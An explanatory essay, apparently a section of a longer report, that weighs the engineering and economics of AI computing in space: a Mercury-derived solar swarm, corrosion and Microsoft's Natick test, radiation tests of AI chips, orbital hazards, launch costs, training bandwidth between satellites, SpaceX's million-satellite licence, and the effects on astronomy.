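Doubling the cycle time doesn't quite double the total time, because each collector has longer to lift material before the next batch arrives. If the lifting also ran at half speed, the total would be about 59 years. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong said that even an inefficient loop would be enough, and the table supports this. He also thought people could build the first square kilometre in about 15 years "if the entire world felt like it".

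The last row of the table reflects a gap in the five assumptions, which cover power but not the mining, processing and launch equipment. The first square kilometre of panels could supply enough power to lift almost 2,900 tonnes per day, so a large launch system would have to be in place from the start and grow 670-fold in five years. NASA's lunar factory, which doubles every year, would grow only 32-fold in that time. Even at that rate, the job would take just 55 years if the doubling never slowed.

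Incomplete closure, meaning that some parts must still come from Earth, is a far bigger problem. The collectors would have a total mass of 1.65 × 10²³ kg. If 1% of that had to come from Earth, it would outweigh all the water in the oceans, and shipping it at a million tonnes per year would take more than a trillion years. Even one part in a billion would come to 165 billion tonnes. The plan therefore works only if machines on or near Mercury can make every part of the collectors and of the equipment that builds them.

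Heat would also limit how fast Mercury could be taken apart. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the paper, directing the Sun's whole output at Mercury would heat its surface to about 97,000 K. Even on the post's generous assumption that lifting material produces only as much waste heat as useful work, a surface at 4,000 K, about the highest melting point of any known material, would need at least about 50 years to radiate that heat. At 1,000 K, still far too hot for today's electronics, it would need about 14,000 years.

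The builders could avoid most of this by making lighter collectors. The figure of 3.92 kg per square metre comes from dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of the swarm, and is enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on a network of struts, is more likely. Not counting the struts, the film for the whole swarm would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. If half of the mined material were still usable, the builders would need to remove 0.2% of the planet, a layer about three kilometres deep. Under the blog post's assumption about waste heat, they could do that in roughly 45 years with the surface at 1,000 K. But most of Mercury's iron is in its core, so they would have to make the film from whatever metals the crust contains.

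## Corrosion, living things and the hazards of space

Computers that machines built in space from local material would also have to last, and Moravec expected that they would last well. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that the sunlit vacuum is "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics as it is lethal" to organic life, and that this was why sending machines into the Solar System was already fairly cheap. *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics*, a recent forum essay, applies the idea to a superintelligence. It says the superintelligence's systems would stay intact longer away from moisture and corrosion and would suffer less mechanical strain in low gravity.

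The two Voyager probes support Moravec's argument. NASA launched them in 1977, and both were still sending data more than 45 years later. But engineers built their computers specially for space, with only tens of kilobytes of memory. AI runs on very different chips, and on the ground its owners can already protect them from most of the harmful air and water.

### What air, water and living things do to machines

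Metal corrodes fastest under a thin film of water. Dust and polluted air make the damage worse. Above a certain humidity, dust absorbs water and turns into a corrosive paste. The paste can cause a short circuit on a circuit board, where conductors may be a fraction of a millimetre apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) cites an experiment in which zinc corroded about nine times as fast at 95% relative humidity as at 75%, with the same amount of sulphur dioxide in the air. It also cites research showing that humidity has little effect on computers when the air is clean.

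Some data centres save money by cooling their servers with outside air, which is harder to keep clean and dry. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) studied nine large data centres, focusing mainly on disk drives. The nine sites held over a million disks, and six of the sites were in hot, humid places, according to Buildings' *Beware Humidity in Free-Cooled Data Centers*. Humidity did far more harm than heat or changes in temperature. Disks failed so often at sites without humidity control that the annual failure rates alone were enough to identify those sites.

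Even slight exposure can matter. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) describes electrical arcs in particle-accelerator equipment that always occurred when the weather turned from dry to humid. As a remedy, it describes a sealed rack that recirculates air past the electronics and removes the heat with cold water.

Living things do damage too. Rodents gnaw cables, insects nest in warm equipment and mould grows on damp circuit boards. Storms and floods can cut off the power or wreck the building. None of this happens in the vacuum of space, but on the ground, seals, filters, dry air and a well-chosen site prevent much of it. Technicians still have to come inside, though, and they sometimes knock things loose.

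### Microsoft's data centre on the sea floor

Microsoft's Project Natick tested how much a sealed container helps. In June 2018 it placed a steel cylinder, 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, 36 metres down on the sea floor off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to Microsoft, the cylinder held 12 racks with 864 servers, used 240 kilowatts, and contained dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. Fans cooled the servers, and pipes carrying seawater removed the heat. Nobody opened the cylinder for two years.

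DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives slightly lower server counts, with 855 under water and 135 in an ordinary data centre for comparison. After 25 months and eight days, six of the underwater servers (0.7%) and eight of those on land (5.9%) had failed, which is about 0.33% and 2.8% a year.

The benefit was very probably real. If the container had made no difference, the chance of eight or more of the 14 failures occurring in the small group on land would have been less than one in 5,000. But the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few failures. The measured ratio between the two failure rates was 8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to about 24.

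The cause is also uncertain. When the cylinder came up, Microsoft reported that the team mainly suspected the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people to jostle components. DCD also mentions the steady temperature. A later Microsoft account, based on a preliminary analysis, mainly credits the lack of humidity and oxygen. The experiment changed all of these conditions at once, so it can't separate their effects. A third group of servers, in nitrogen on land with technicians coming and going, would have helped to do so.

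A sealed container on land can provide all of these conditions, so it hardly matters to the question of moving to space which of them helped most. Spencer Fowers, a member of the Natick team, called the nitrogen atmosphere "pretty benign", and Moravec had also used the word "benign" for the vacuum. Algae, barnacles and sea anemones as big as cantaloupes had grown on the outside of the Natick container, but they couldn't reach the servers.

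Microsoft has since ended the project, although its head of cloud operations told DCD that it had worked. Its engineers also tried a similar approach on land, submerging servers in a closed tank of fluid that boils at 50 °C at a data centre in Quincy, Washington. They expected these servers to fail as rarely as those in the sea. Moravec expected automated companies to move first to places on Earth that people find too hot, too dry, too poisonous or too remote. An AI that wanted to avoid moisture and accidental damage by technicians could do the same, and a nitrogen-filled hall in a desert would be much easier to reach than orbit.

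### Radiation and Google's test of its chips

Air corrodes computers, but it also protects them from radiation. The air above each square metre of ground weighs about ten tonnes, as much as a slab of aluminium of the same area and nearly four metres thick. A sealed container on Earth keeps corrosive air away from the computers while the atmosphere outside still shields them, whereas a satellite has to carry its own shielding.

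The radiation is mostly fast protons from the Sun, from belts of particles trapped by Earth's magnetic field, and from outside the Solar System. It harms chips in two ways. As the total dose grows, electric charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors stop working properly. This dose is measured in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram. A single particle can also flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back at any time.

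Satellite builders often use chips hardened against radiation. Van Berkel rules these out for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several generations behind them. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests ordinary chips. The team ran Google's Trillium AI chip and its host computer in a proton beam from a cyclotron. They expect a chip in a sunny low orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 over a five-year mission.

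The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose in the planned orbit. The one chip given 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried, still ran the other tests correctly. A chip in that orbit would take a century to receive that much radiation.

This margin depends on the shielding. For a similar orbit, Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rad behind only a few millimetres of aluminium. At that rate the memory would reach 2,000 rad after two years. Thicker shielding adds little to a satellite's mass if it covers only the computers. Aluminium 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a box around a standard rack would weigh about 250 kg. At Turyshev's figure of roughly 40 kg per kilowatt, a satellite with a 100-kilowatt rack would weigh about four tonnes, and the box would be about 6% of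 that.

Flipped bits are a bigger problem, especially when many chips work on the same task. The table shows the average time between faults at 150 rad a year, calculated from Google's measurements.

| Fault | Dose per fault | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rad | 41 days | 6 minutes |
| Memory error that the hardware detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 107 days | 15 minutes |
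| Crash | 5,000 rad | 33 years | 29 hours |

A chip that answers one request per second would give about one wrong answer in three million, a rate that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think is probably acceptable. They are less sure about training, in which thousands of chips may work together for weeks and one chip's error can spoil the work of the rest.

Turyshev has a formula for the time lost when a fault sends a job back to its last saved copy. In simplified form, the share lost is

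c/τ + (r + τ/2)/F

where τ is the time between saves, c is the time each save takes, r is the time needed to recover from a fault, and F is the average time between faults. Saving more often costs more time but leaves less work to repeat. Suppose a save takes 10 seconds and a recovery 30. If 10,000 chips suffer a memory error every 15 minutes, they do best to save every two minutes or so, and they lose about 18% of their time. A job on 1,000 chips would lose about 5%. Neither figure covers the wrong results that come without warning, which software would have to catch in some other way, such as doing important calculations twice.

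Chips may also become more vulnerable. Bedingfield, Leach and Alexander warned in *Spacecraft System Failures and Anomalies Attributed to the Natural Space Environment* (1996) that smaller, faster electronics were making spacecraft more susceptible to their surroundings. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, chips' sensitivity to radiation has fallen over the years, but the improvement stops with the most advanced chips, those beyond what the industry calls the 5-nanometre generation. A proton beam also can't fully reproduce cosmic rays, which include heavier nuclei that each deposit far more charge.

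The rest of the computer has to withstand radiation too. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, put a smaller AI processor in a proton beam and recorded both outages and wrong outputs. All nine outages began when the beam was wide enough to hit the memory and other circuits on the board, rather than when a narrower beam was centred on the processor. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends hardened parts for the most critical functions and ordinary AI chips for the rest, with error-correcting memory, saved copies of the work and checks on the output.

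*On the Edge of the Edge* (Smith, 2021) describes how Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent two ordinary, unmodified computers to the International Space Station and kept two identical ones on Earth. In 657 days the computers on the station never gave a wrong answer, although they had more correctable errors than the ones on Earth. Nine of their 20 solid-state disks failed, but spare copies preserved the data. A data centre on Earth would probably have lost one disk or none. The computers were inside the station, with air and a crew, so the experiment tested the effects of radiation more than those of vacuum.

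### Other hazards in orbit

Low Earth orbit still contains traces of oxygen, which ultraviolet light splits into single atoms. A satellite hits these atoms at 7.6 km per second, and each impact delivers about 4.8 electronvolts, more than enough to break the bonds between carbon atoms in a plastic. At the space station's height, unprotected plastic film facing the direction of travel can lose several hundredths of a millimetre of thickness a year. A thin coating of silicon dioxide prevents most of this erosion because it is already fully oxidised.

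Vacuum also causes more mechanical problems than Moravec suggested. Many ordinary lubricants evaporate, and clean metal surfaces can weld together on contact. Engineers have special lubricants and coatings for this, but an excavator or a robot arm needs far more of them than a computer with no moving parts.

Debris is harder to guard against. Two objects in low orbit can meet at 10 km per second. At that speed, a one-gram fragment carries 50,000 joules, as much as a one-tonne car travelling at 36 km per hour. Small satellites limit the loss from a single hit. By Turyshev's figures, losing a 100-kilowatt satellite removes 0.01% of a gigawatt data centre's capacity, while losing a 10-megawatt one removes 1%. But satellites that exchange data quickly have to fly close together, and in Google's design neighbours are only 100 to 200 metres apart. Van Berkel warns that debris from one damaged satellite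 could hit the next and start a cascade, known as the Kessler syndrome.

A satellite that passes through Earth's shadow on every 96-minute orbit also heats and cools about 5,500 times a year. Its joints and solar panels slowly work loose or crack because their materials expand by different amounts. The always-sunny orbit along the day-night line avoids most of this strain.

In higher orbits, electrons from the radiation belts build up on and inside a satellite until they discharge like a small bolt of lightning. Two Canadian television satellites failed within hours of each other in 1994 when a solar storm caused such discharges, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Pinpoint Cause of Mysterious Electrical Surges on Satellites*. Space Daily reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory later used a satellite with detectors for both electrons and discharges, and found more than 270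 periods of frequent discharges in just over a year. In about three quarters of cases, a surge of electrons came 24 to 45 minutes earlier, which might give an operator time to shut down delicate equipment.

Solar storms can also drag down satellites in low orbits by heating the upper atmosphere, which makes it expand. In February 2022 SpaceX lost about 40 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites to such a storm.

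These hazards cause fewer failures than one might expect. ROOM (2025), a space magazine, analysed the faults behind insurance losses in orbit between 2004 and 2023. Design errors or poor quality control accounted for 69%, and damage during launch for another 7%, which leaves at most 24% for the space environment. However, the owners of insured satellites usually pay for parts that suit the environment, so the figures are less encouraging for satellites full of ordinary AI chips. The launch damage also counts against the idea that low gravity spares machines from strain, since every machine from Earth must first survive the shaking of a rocket.

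### The Moon and deep space

The hazards depend on the site. In the table, the doses for Earth orbits are Turyshev's rough estimates for chips behind a few millimetres of aluminium. Those for the Moon and deep space come from scaling up radiation readings from China's Chang'e 4 lander and from NASA's Curiosity rover during its flight to Mars.

| Site | Dose in five years | Heating and cooling | Other main hazards |
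|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, 550 km | 3,000–6,000 rad | 15 times a day | Debris, atomic oxygen |
| Low orbit along the day-night line, 600 km | About 5,000 rad | Very little | Debris, atomic oxygen |
| Low orbit, 1,200 km | 12,000–20,000 rad | 13 times a day | Debris |
| Geostationary orbit, 35,786 km | 20,000–30,000 rad | Once a day in two seasons a year | Electrical charging |
| Lunar surface | About 60 rad, plus solar storms | Once a month, by nearly 300 °C | Dust, micrometeoroids |
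| Deep space, at Earth's distance from the Sun | About 100 rad, plus solar storms | Very little | Micrometeoroids |

Radiation beyond Earth orbit is a little more hazardous than the low doses suggest. Away from the radiation belts, the steady dose comes from cosmic rays, whose heavy nuclei cause more faults per rad than protons do. Earth's magnetic field also no longer deflects particles from solar storms, and a large storm could deliver a larger dose in a few days than cosmic rays do in five years.

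On the Moon, an AI could bury its computers. Less than two centimetres of lunar soil weighs as much as 10 mm of aluminium covering the same area, and a few metres would stop most cosmic rays and smooth out the changes in temperature. Pipes would then have to carry the computers' heat to radiators on the surface. Lunar dust is also sharp, clings to surfaces and is more abrasive than dust on Earth. It scratched the Apollo astronauts' visors and clogged their seals.

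Deep space comes closest to Moravec's description. It has no atomic oxygen and almost no man-made debris, and sunlight and temperature hardly vary. But machines there would need thick shielding, perhaps made of asteroid rock, and a spare part from Earth could take months or years to arrive.

### What a longer life would be worth

On Earth, a technician can replace a failed AI chip easily and cheaply. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this "obviously impracticable in space" and suggest sending spare chips from the start. Microsoft likewise planned to switch off failed servers in its underwater data centres and replace the whole set every five years, but a ship could bring the Natick cylinder back up in a day.

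Turyshev provides a way to compare the sites. If machines fail at a steady rate of λ per year and nobody repairs them, the cost of each unit of computing over T years rises by a factor of

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

The factor is 1.07 for the Natick servers on land, with λ at 0.028 and T at five years, and 1.01 for those in the sealed container. Keeping out air, water and people therefore lowered the cost of computing by about 6%, or less if one counts the repairs that people can make on land. Turyshev's example for satellites, a loss of 10% a year from all causes, gives a factor of 1.27, and a loss of 20% gives 1.58. Both rates are illustrative, not measured. A satellite's annual loss rate would have to be below 2.8% to do better than an ordinary server hall with no repairs, and no higher than 0.33% to match the sealed container.

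Better robots could reduce losses in space by replacing failed parts. They could also do this on Earth, working inside a nitrogen-filled hall and fetching spares from the next building. Robots would therefore help an AI cope with the hazards of space, but they would not make space more durable than Earth as a site. Protection from attackers is a separate matter, because sealing a building is much less effective against them than against damp.

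These differences would matter little to an AI that was growing fast. A system that would otherwise double every year could lose a tenth of its existing infrastructure annually and still grow a thousandfold in just under eleven years instead of ten. Moravec was right that machines can survive in places that would kill people, which supports the premise that they can use what is there. But the lack of air and living things gives an AI very little reason to prefer those places to a sealed building on Earth.

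## What orbital data centres cost and can do

Companies have begun to put AI chips into orbit, so far on a tiny scale, which provides some direct evidence on whether the advantages of a site in space outweigh the disadvantages. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a satellite of about 60 kg with a single Nvidia H100, a chip that uses up to 700 watts. It then used the chip to run a small language model and to train an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare.

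Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet as companies pour billions*, reports that the satellite is working as expected and will run experiments for about a year. It can't shed heat as fast as the chips produce it, so Google runs them for 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool. These short runs are enough to find out how the chips cope with launch and radiation, but a commercial data centre has to run nearly all the time.

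### A million satellites by 2040

SpaceX has much larger plans. In June 2026 it unveiled AI1, a satellite with 150 kilowatts of computing power. The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers ahead of $75B IPO* (2026) gives it a 70-metre wingspan and a liquid-cooled radiator. Despite the word "launches" in that title, SpaceX had shown only a design. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes the economics as unproven.

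SpaceX applied on 30 January to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator. In March, SpaceX answered objectors with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which cites surging demand for AI computing. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, calls the approval the first US authorisation of its kind and describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across, orbiting at 500 to 1,002 km.

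Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the approval requires SpaceX to have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. To keep exactly to this timetable, SpaceX would have to launch about 365 satellites a day between 2035 and 2038, and nearly 700 a day after that. If each satellite lasted five years, the company would then need to launch 550 a day to replace old ones. At 150 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 150 gigawatts, about three times what all the world's data centres used on average in 2024. But the licence only sets a maximum number of satellites, and SpaceX could meet the first deadline by launching one.

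Blue Origin also asked in March for permission to launch 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) lists an application from Starcloud for up to 88,000. Adaspace, a Chinese company, had launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 by May 2025. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, counts nine companies planning orbital data centres. Of the five American companies, only SpaceX has the FCC's approval.

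### The price of a kilogram in orbit

Whether anyone builds these fleets depends heavily on launch prices. The public price of a dedicated flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is about $3,400 per kilogram, by Turyshev's figures. ARK Invest, an investment firm, estimates that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen by 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram. Both figures may be right, because the first is what SpaceX charges customers and the second is what it spends.

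The orbital plans depend on Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX intends to reuse completely. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink internet satellites before an engine problem ended the mission early (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). It flew again on 14 November (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Van Berkel assumes that Starship will lower the launch price to $200 per kilogram.

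Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google reach the same figure from SpaceX's launch history. They find that its price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If the trend continues, the price will drop below $200 by about 2035. That would require around 180 Starship flights a year, about as many as SpaceX made in 2025 with the far smaller Falcon 9. With 70% fewer flights, the price would still fall to about $300.

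They also estimate the price from Starship's published specifications. If SpaceX reuses each part ten times, a launch would cost it no more than about $60 per kilogram, and even with a 75% profit margin the price would stay below $250. A hundred reuses would cut the cost to $15 or less. These estimates depend on reuse that SpaceX has not yet achieved with Starship.

The Google team calculates that at $200 per kilogram, launching satellites like today's Starlinks would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of solar power, spread over the life of the satellite. That is within the range US data centres pay for energy, $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the team says that it is not a full economic analysis.

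### How much a satellite can cost

Turyshev counts more of the costs. For computing that serves users on Earth, he concludes that an orbital data centre can compete only if

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

Here L is the price of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the mass in orbit, in kilograms, per kilowatt of computing. C_link and C_ops are the costs per kilowatt of communicating with the ground and of operating the fleet. C_ground is what owners on Earth pay per kilowatt for the building, electrical equipment and cooling, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000. The cost of the chips appears on neither side because owners in orbit and on Earth both have to buy them.

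The mass comes mostly from equipment that no satellite of this kind can do without. In Turyshev's main example, each kilowatt needs 17 kg of solar panels and 12.5 kg of radiators. Structure, engines, shielding, communications and the housing for the chips add another 5 to 30 kg, which makes 34 to 59 kg in all. At 40 kg, and with nothing to pay for communications or operations, the most an owner can spend on launch and construction together is

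$10,000 / 40 = $250 per kilogram, or $40,000 / 40 = $1,000 per kilogram

depending on how expensive the alternative on the ground is. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations lowers the limit by another $25 per kilogram.

Musk assumes a satellite that is much lighter per kilowatt. His plan, as van Berkel quotes it, is to launch a million tons of satellites a year at 100 kilowatts per ton, which is 10 kg per kilowatt. With m = 10, the same condition gives a higher limit of between $1,000 and $4,000 per kilogram. The upper figure applies where building on the ground is most expensive, and it would cover today's Falcon 9 price with $600 per kilogram left to build the satellite. The launch alone would still cost 3.4 times the lower figure, which applies where building on the ground is cheapest.

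The difference in mass explains a fourfold difference in cost, and the rest of the gap depends on launch and construction prices. The table shows what launching one gigawatt of computing would cost.

| Launch price per kilogram | At 10 kg per kilowatt | At 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $3,400 (Falcon 9 today) | $34 billion | $136 billion |
| $1,000 (ARK's estimate) | $10 billion | $40 billion |
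| $200 (hoped for from Starship) | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The ground equipment that a satellite replaces costs $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch would therefore be affordable even for the heavier satellite, and the comparison would depend mainly on the cost of construction. If building a satellite cost $1,000 per kilogram, launch and construction together would cost $12 billion per gigawatt at Musk's figure for mass, which is close to the cheapest site on Earth, and $48 billion at Turyshev's, which is more than the most expensive.

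Musk's figure for mass per kilowatt looks too low for anything SpaceX could launch soon. Spacecraft solar arrays produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram. Even with the best arrays and the lightest radiators in Turyshev's range, his example would need about 15 kg per kilowatt before adding the computers and the rest of the spacecraft. Van Berkel estimates that the latest Starlink satellites, which carry no AI chips, weigh about 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power. Nvidia's 120-kilowatt rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or 11 kg per kilowatt, although a satellite could do without much of the rack's steel. An AI1 would have to weigh 1.5 tonnes in total to match Musk's figure. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh six tonnes.

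Turyshev's limit compares purchase prices, which leaves out two large differences between the sites. A building and its electrical equipment may last 15 years, while a satellite in low orbit lasts about five. On the other hand, the satellite's owner pays no electricity bill. Spreading each purchase over its life, ignoring interest, and using Google's range for energy costs, the limit at 40 kg per kilowatt becomes

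($10,000/15 + $570) × 5/40 ≈ $155 per kilogram

at a cheap site on the ground, and about $710 at an expensive one. The two corrections partly cancel, and orbit comes out somewhat worse than before.

A satellite's short life matters more if chips keep improving. The owner of a data centre on the ground can put new chips into an old building, but a satellite's panels and radiators can only power and cool the chips it was launched with. In one of Turyshev's examples, 10% of satellites fail each year and the best chips on the ground do 20% more work per watt each year. Together, these almost double the cost of each unit of computing over five years, measured against the best chips then available.

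### Sending data to and from the ground

The condition also includes the link to the ground, which Turyshev treats as a separate limit because some work would be impossible in orbit at any price. A laser can send 200 gigabits per second from a satellite to the ground, but only when a receiver is in view and no cloud is in the way. In his example, the satellite can see one of four ground stations 20% of the time, clouds cover all four about 6% of the time, and overheads use 30% of the capacity, so the average is about 26 gigabits per second.

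A 100-kilowatt satellite could use its laser link to exchange up to 148 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing. A 10-megawatt satellite with the same laser could exchange only 1.5 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. Services that constantly read from large stores of data on the ground would exceed such limits.

Chatbots would use only a small part of a satellite's link to the ground. At the 0.27 joules per token estimated for Nvidia's next chips, a kilowatt-hour produces about 13 million tokens, or roughly 50 megabytes of text. That is about one part in 3,000 of what the smaller satellite could send. The link could also carry text for training. If it were as fast upwards as downwards, it could carry 15 trillion tokens, about 60 terabytes, in about five hours.

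The link is also a reason to do some computing in orbit. A satellite that photographs the Earth can discard cloudy pictures itself, or report the position of a fire without sending down the image. Turyshev considers this the strongest early use for computers in space, followed by computing on satellites that already relay communications. Neither has to be cheaper than a data centre on the ground, since customers pay for a quicker answer or less traffic.

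### Answering queries and training models

The companies plan to do general AI computing, for which the kind of work matters a great deal. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each carrying about one rack's worth of chips. Each system totals roughly a gigawatt. He considers a language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Once a model is trained, the computers that answer users' queries hardly need to communicate with one another. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can run eight copies of the model, and that more efficient chips will probably soon let each satellite handle its own queries. How quickly a satellite answers would depend mainly on how fast its chips can read their own memory, which is the same in orbit as on the ground. He therefore considers answering queries from orbit promising, if the satellites are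 cheap enough.

Training is harder because thousands of machines have to work on the same model. In his set-up each rack or satellite holds a copy and processes part of a batch of text, then calculates how every parameter should change. Before the next batch, the machines have to average all their results, so a huge amount of data crosses the network at every step. His model puts an upper limit on the speed:

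P ≤ I × B

P is the number of calculations per second that the machines do in total. B is the bisection bandwidth, the data per second that can pass between one half of the machines and the other. I is the number of calculations the machines do for each byte that crosses between the halves. I is proportional to batch size and is about 500,000 for a batch of a million tokens.

On the ground, each rack has 72 cable links, and switches can connect any rack to any other. B is then 28,800 terabytes per second, so much that the chips and not the network limit the speed, at about 2 × 10²¹ calculations per second. In orbit, each satellite has laser links only to its nearest neighbours, with Starlink's current 100 gigabits per second on each. If the satellites form a cube of 20 × 20 × 20, with extra links that join opposite faces, 800 links cross the middle and carry 10 terabytes per second. The limit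 is

500,000 × 10¹³ = 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second

which is 400 times slower than on the ground. A flat grid of satellites has fewer links across the middle and is about 1,800 times slower. Van Berkel notes that the real loss would be larger, because the usual ways of averaging send the data across the middle more than once.

Faster laser links would change this greatly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose links of 10 terabits per second, a hundred times Starlink's rate. These would send many colours of light at once and, at short distances, use several separate beams. The receivers need far more light than Starlink's do, which is why Google's satellites would fly so close together. The team has reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a laboratory bench test.

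Batch size also matters. A batch of a million tokens is small by current standards. Meta reported in 2024 that it used batches of up to 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model. The table applies van Berkel's formula to both changes.

| Links | Tokens per batch | Cube of satellites | Flat grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 1 million | 400 times slower | 1,800 times slower |
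| 100 gigabits per second | 16 million | 25 times slower | 110 times slower |
| 10 terabits per second | 1 million | 4 times slower | 18 times slower |
| 10 terabits per second | 16 million | As fast as on the ground | 10% slower |

The last row is too favourable to orbit, because it leaves out the repeated crossings and the delays as data passes from satellite to satellite. It also assumes that thousands of satellites can stay in formation while each aims four to six laser beams at its neighbours. But it shows that the loss of two to three orders of magnitude depends on particular assumptions and isn't inherent to orbital computing.

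Larger satellites would help only to a limited extent. If each had eight times as many chips, a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 would do the same work, but only a quarter as many links would cross the middle. A single structure big enough to hold all the racks would help more, because cables could connect them as in a building on the ground. At Turyshev's ratio, it would need about 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels for a gigawatt. The Google team prefers small satellites because people or robots would have to assemble such a structure in orbit, and it would be heavier and harder to steer away from debris. Van Berkel also suggests adding satellites that only switch traffic, like the switches in a data centre.

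Training methods could also change. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that averages the results less often than at every step, though Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging at every step. Eight groups of machines each trained a small model for 500 steps before they averaged their results, and the model did as well as one trained in the usual way. Thousands of separate satellites are a much harder case than eight groups. Recent models are also trained partly by generating answers for a grader to score, and satellites could generate those answers with little communication.

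Van Berkel concludes that affordable training of frontier models in orbit is not credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic. His conclusion about the next three years is well supported. The ten-year forecast is much less certain, since faster links and larger batches could together remove most of the gap he calculates.

### Musk's forecast and SpaceX's caution

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two years, or "three at the latest", which means by January 2029. SpaceX was more careful in its May securities filing, where it has legal reasons not to overstate its prospects. Van Berkel reports that the company told investors that launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year depends on unproven or new innovations, and that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

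The two statements are in tension, but both could be true. A small fleet could be cheap long before SpaceX can launch 100 gigawatts a year, and companies routinely warn investors about what might go wrong. But low prices depend on large volumes. Google estimates that launch prices won't fall to $200 per kilogram until about 2035, even if Starship flies 180 times a year. Launching Musk's million tons a year would take about 5,000 flights, or nearly 14 a day, if each carried the 200 tonnes that van Berkel assumes. The forecasts van Berkel cites put the world's investment in AI data centres in 2030 well below 100 gigawatts, so it isn't clear who would buy that much computing.

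The first satellites may well arrive on time. Griessel (2026) reported in October, in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner Than You Think*, that satellite-based computing may be here by 2027. Their arrival would show that SpaceX can build them. To judge whether they are the cheapest way to run AI, we would also need to know their mass, build cost and lifespan. On present evidence, Musk's date looks several years too early for general computing.

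### Costs that fall on other people

These sums leave out the harm to people who neither own nor use the satellites, most clearly astronomers. According to Marcia Smith, the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, so no regulator in the United States weighed them before the approval.

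Marcy estimates how bright 5-gigawatt orbital data centres would look, assuming panels 4 km on each side, which would appear nearly as wide as the Moon. Scaling up from Starlink satellites, he finds that they would be several times brighter than Venus for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise. He also expects them to hide stars for several seconds, but a 4 km panel moving at 7.6 km per second would pass in front of a star in about half a second.

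SpaceX's satellites are far smaller. At Turyshev's ratio, each would need about 850 square metres of panels to generate 150 kilowatts, eight times the panel area of a current Starlink. By Marcy's method, each would look like a faint star, just bright enough to see with the naked eye in a dark sky. But if a million were spread evenly around the Earth at 550 km, about 40,000 would be above the horizon at any moment. Most would be low in the sky and therefore fainter. Even so, around dusk and dawn, when the satellites catch the sunlight, they could outnumber the visible stars, since only about 4,500 stars can be seen with the naked eye at one time.

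Even satellites painted black would have to emit all their power as infrared light, day and night, which van Berkel calls a major headache for infrared astronomy. Electronics also leak radio waves, and the LOFAR radio telescope has already detected unintended emissions from Starlink satellites. For operators of other spacecraft, more satellites mean more manoeuvres to avoid collisions and more debris if one fails.

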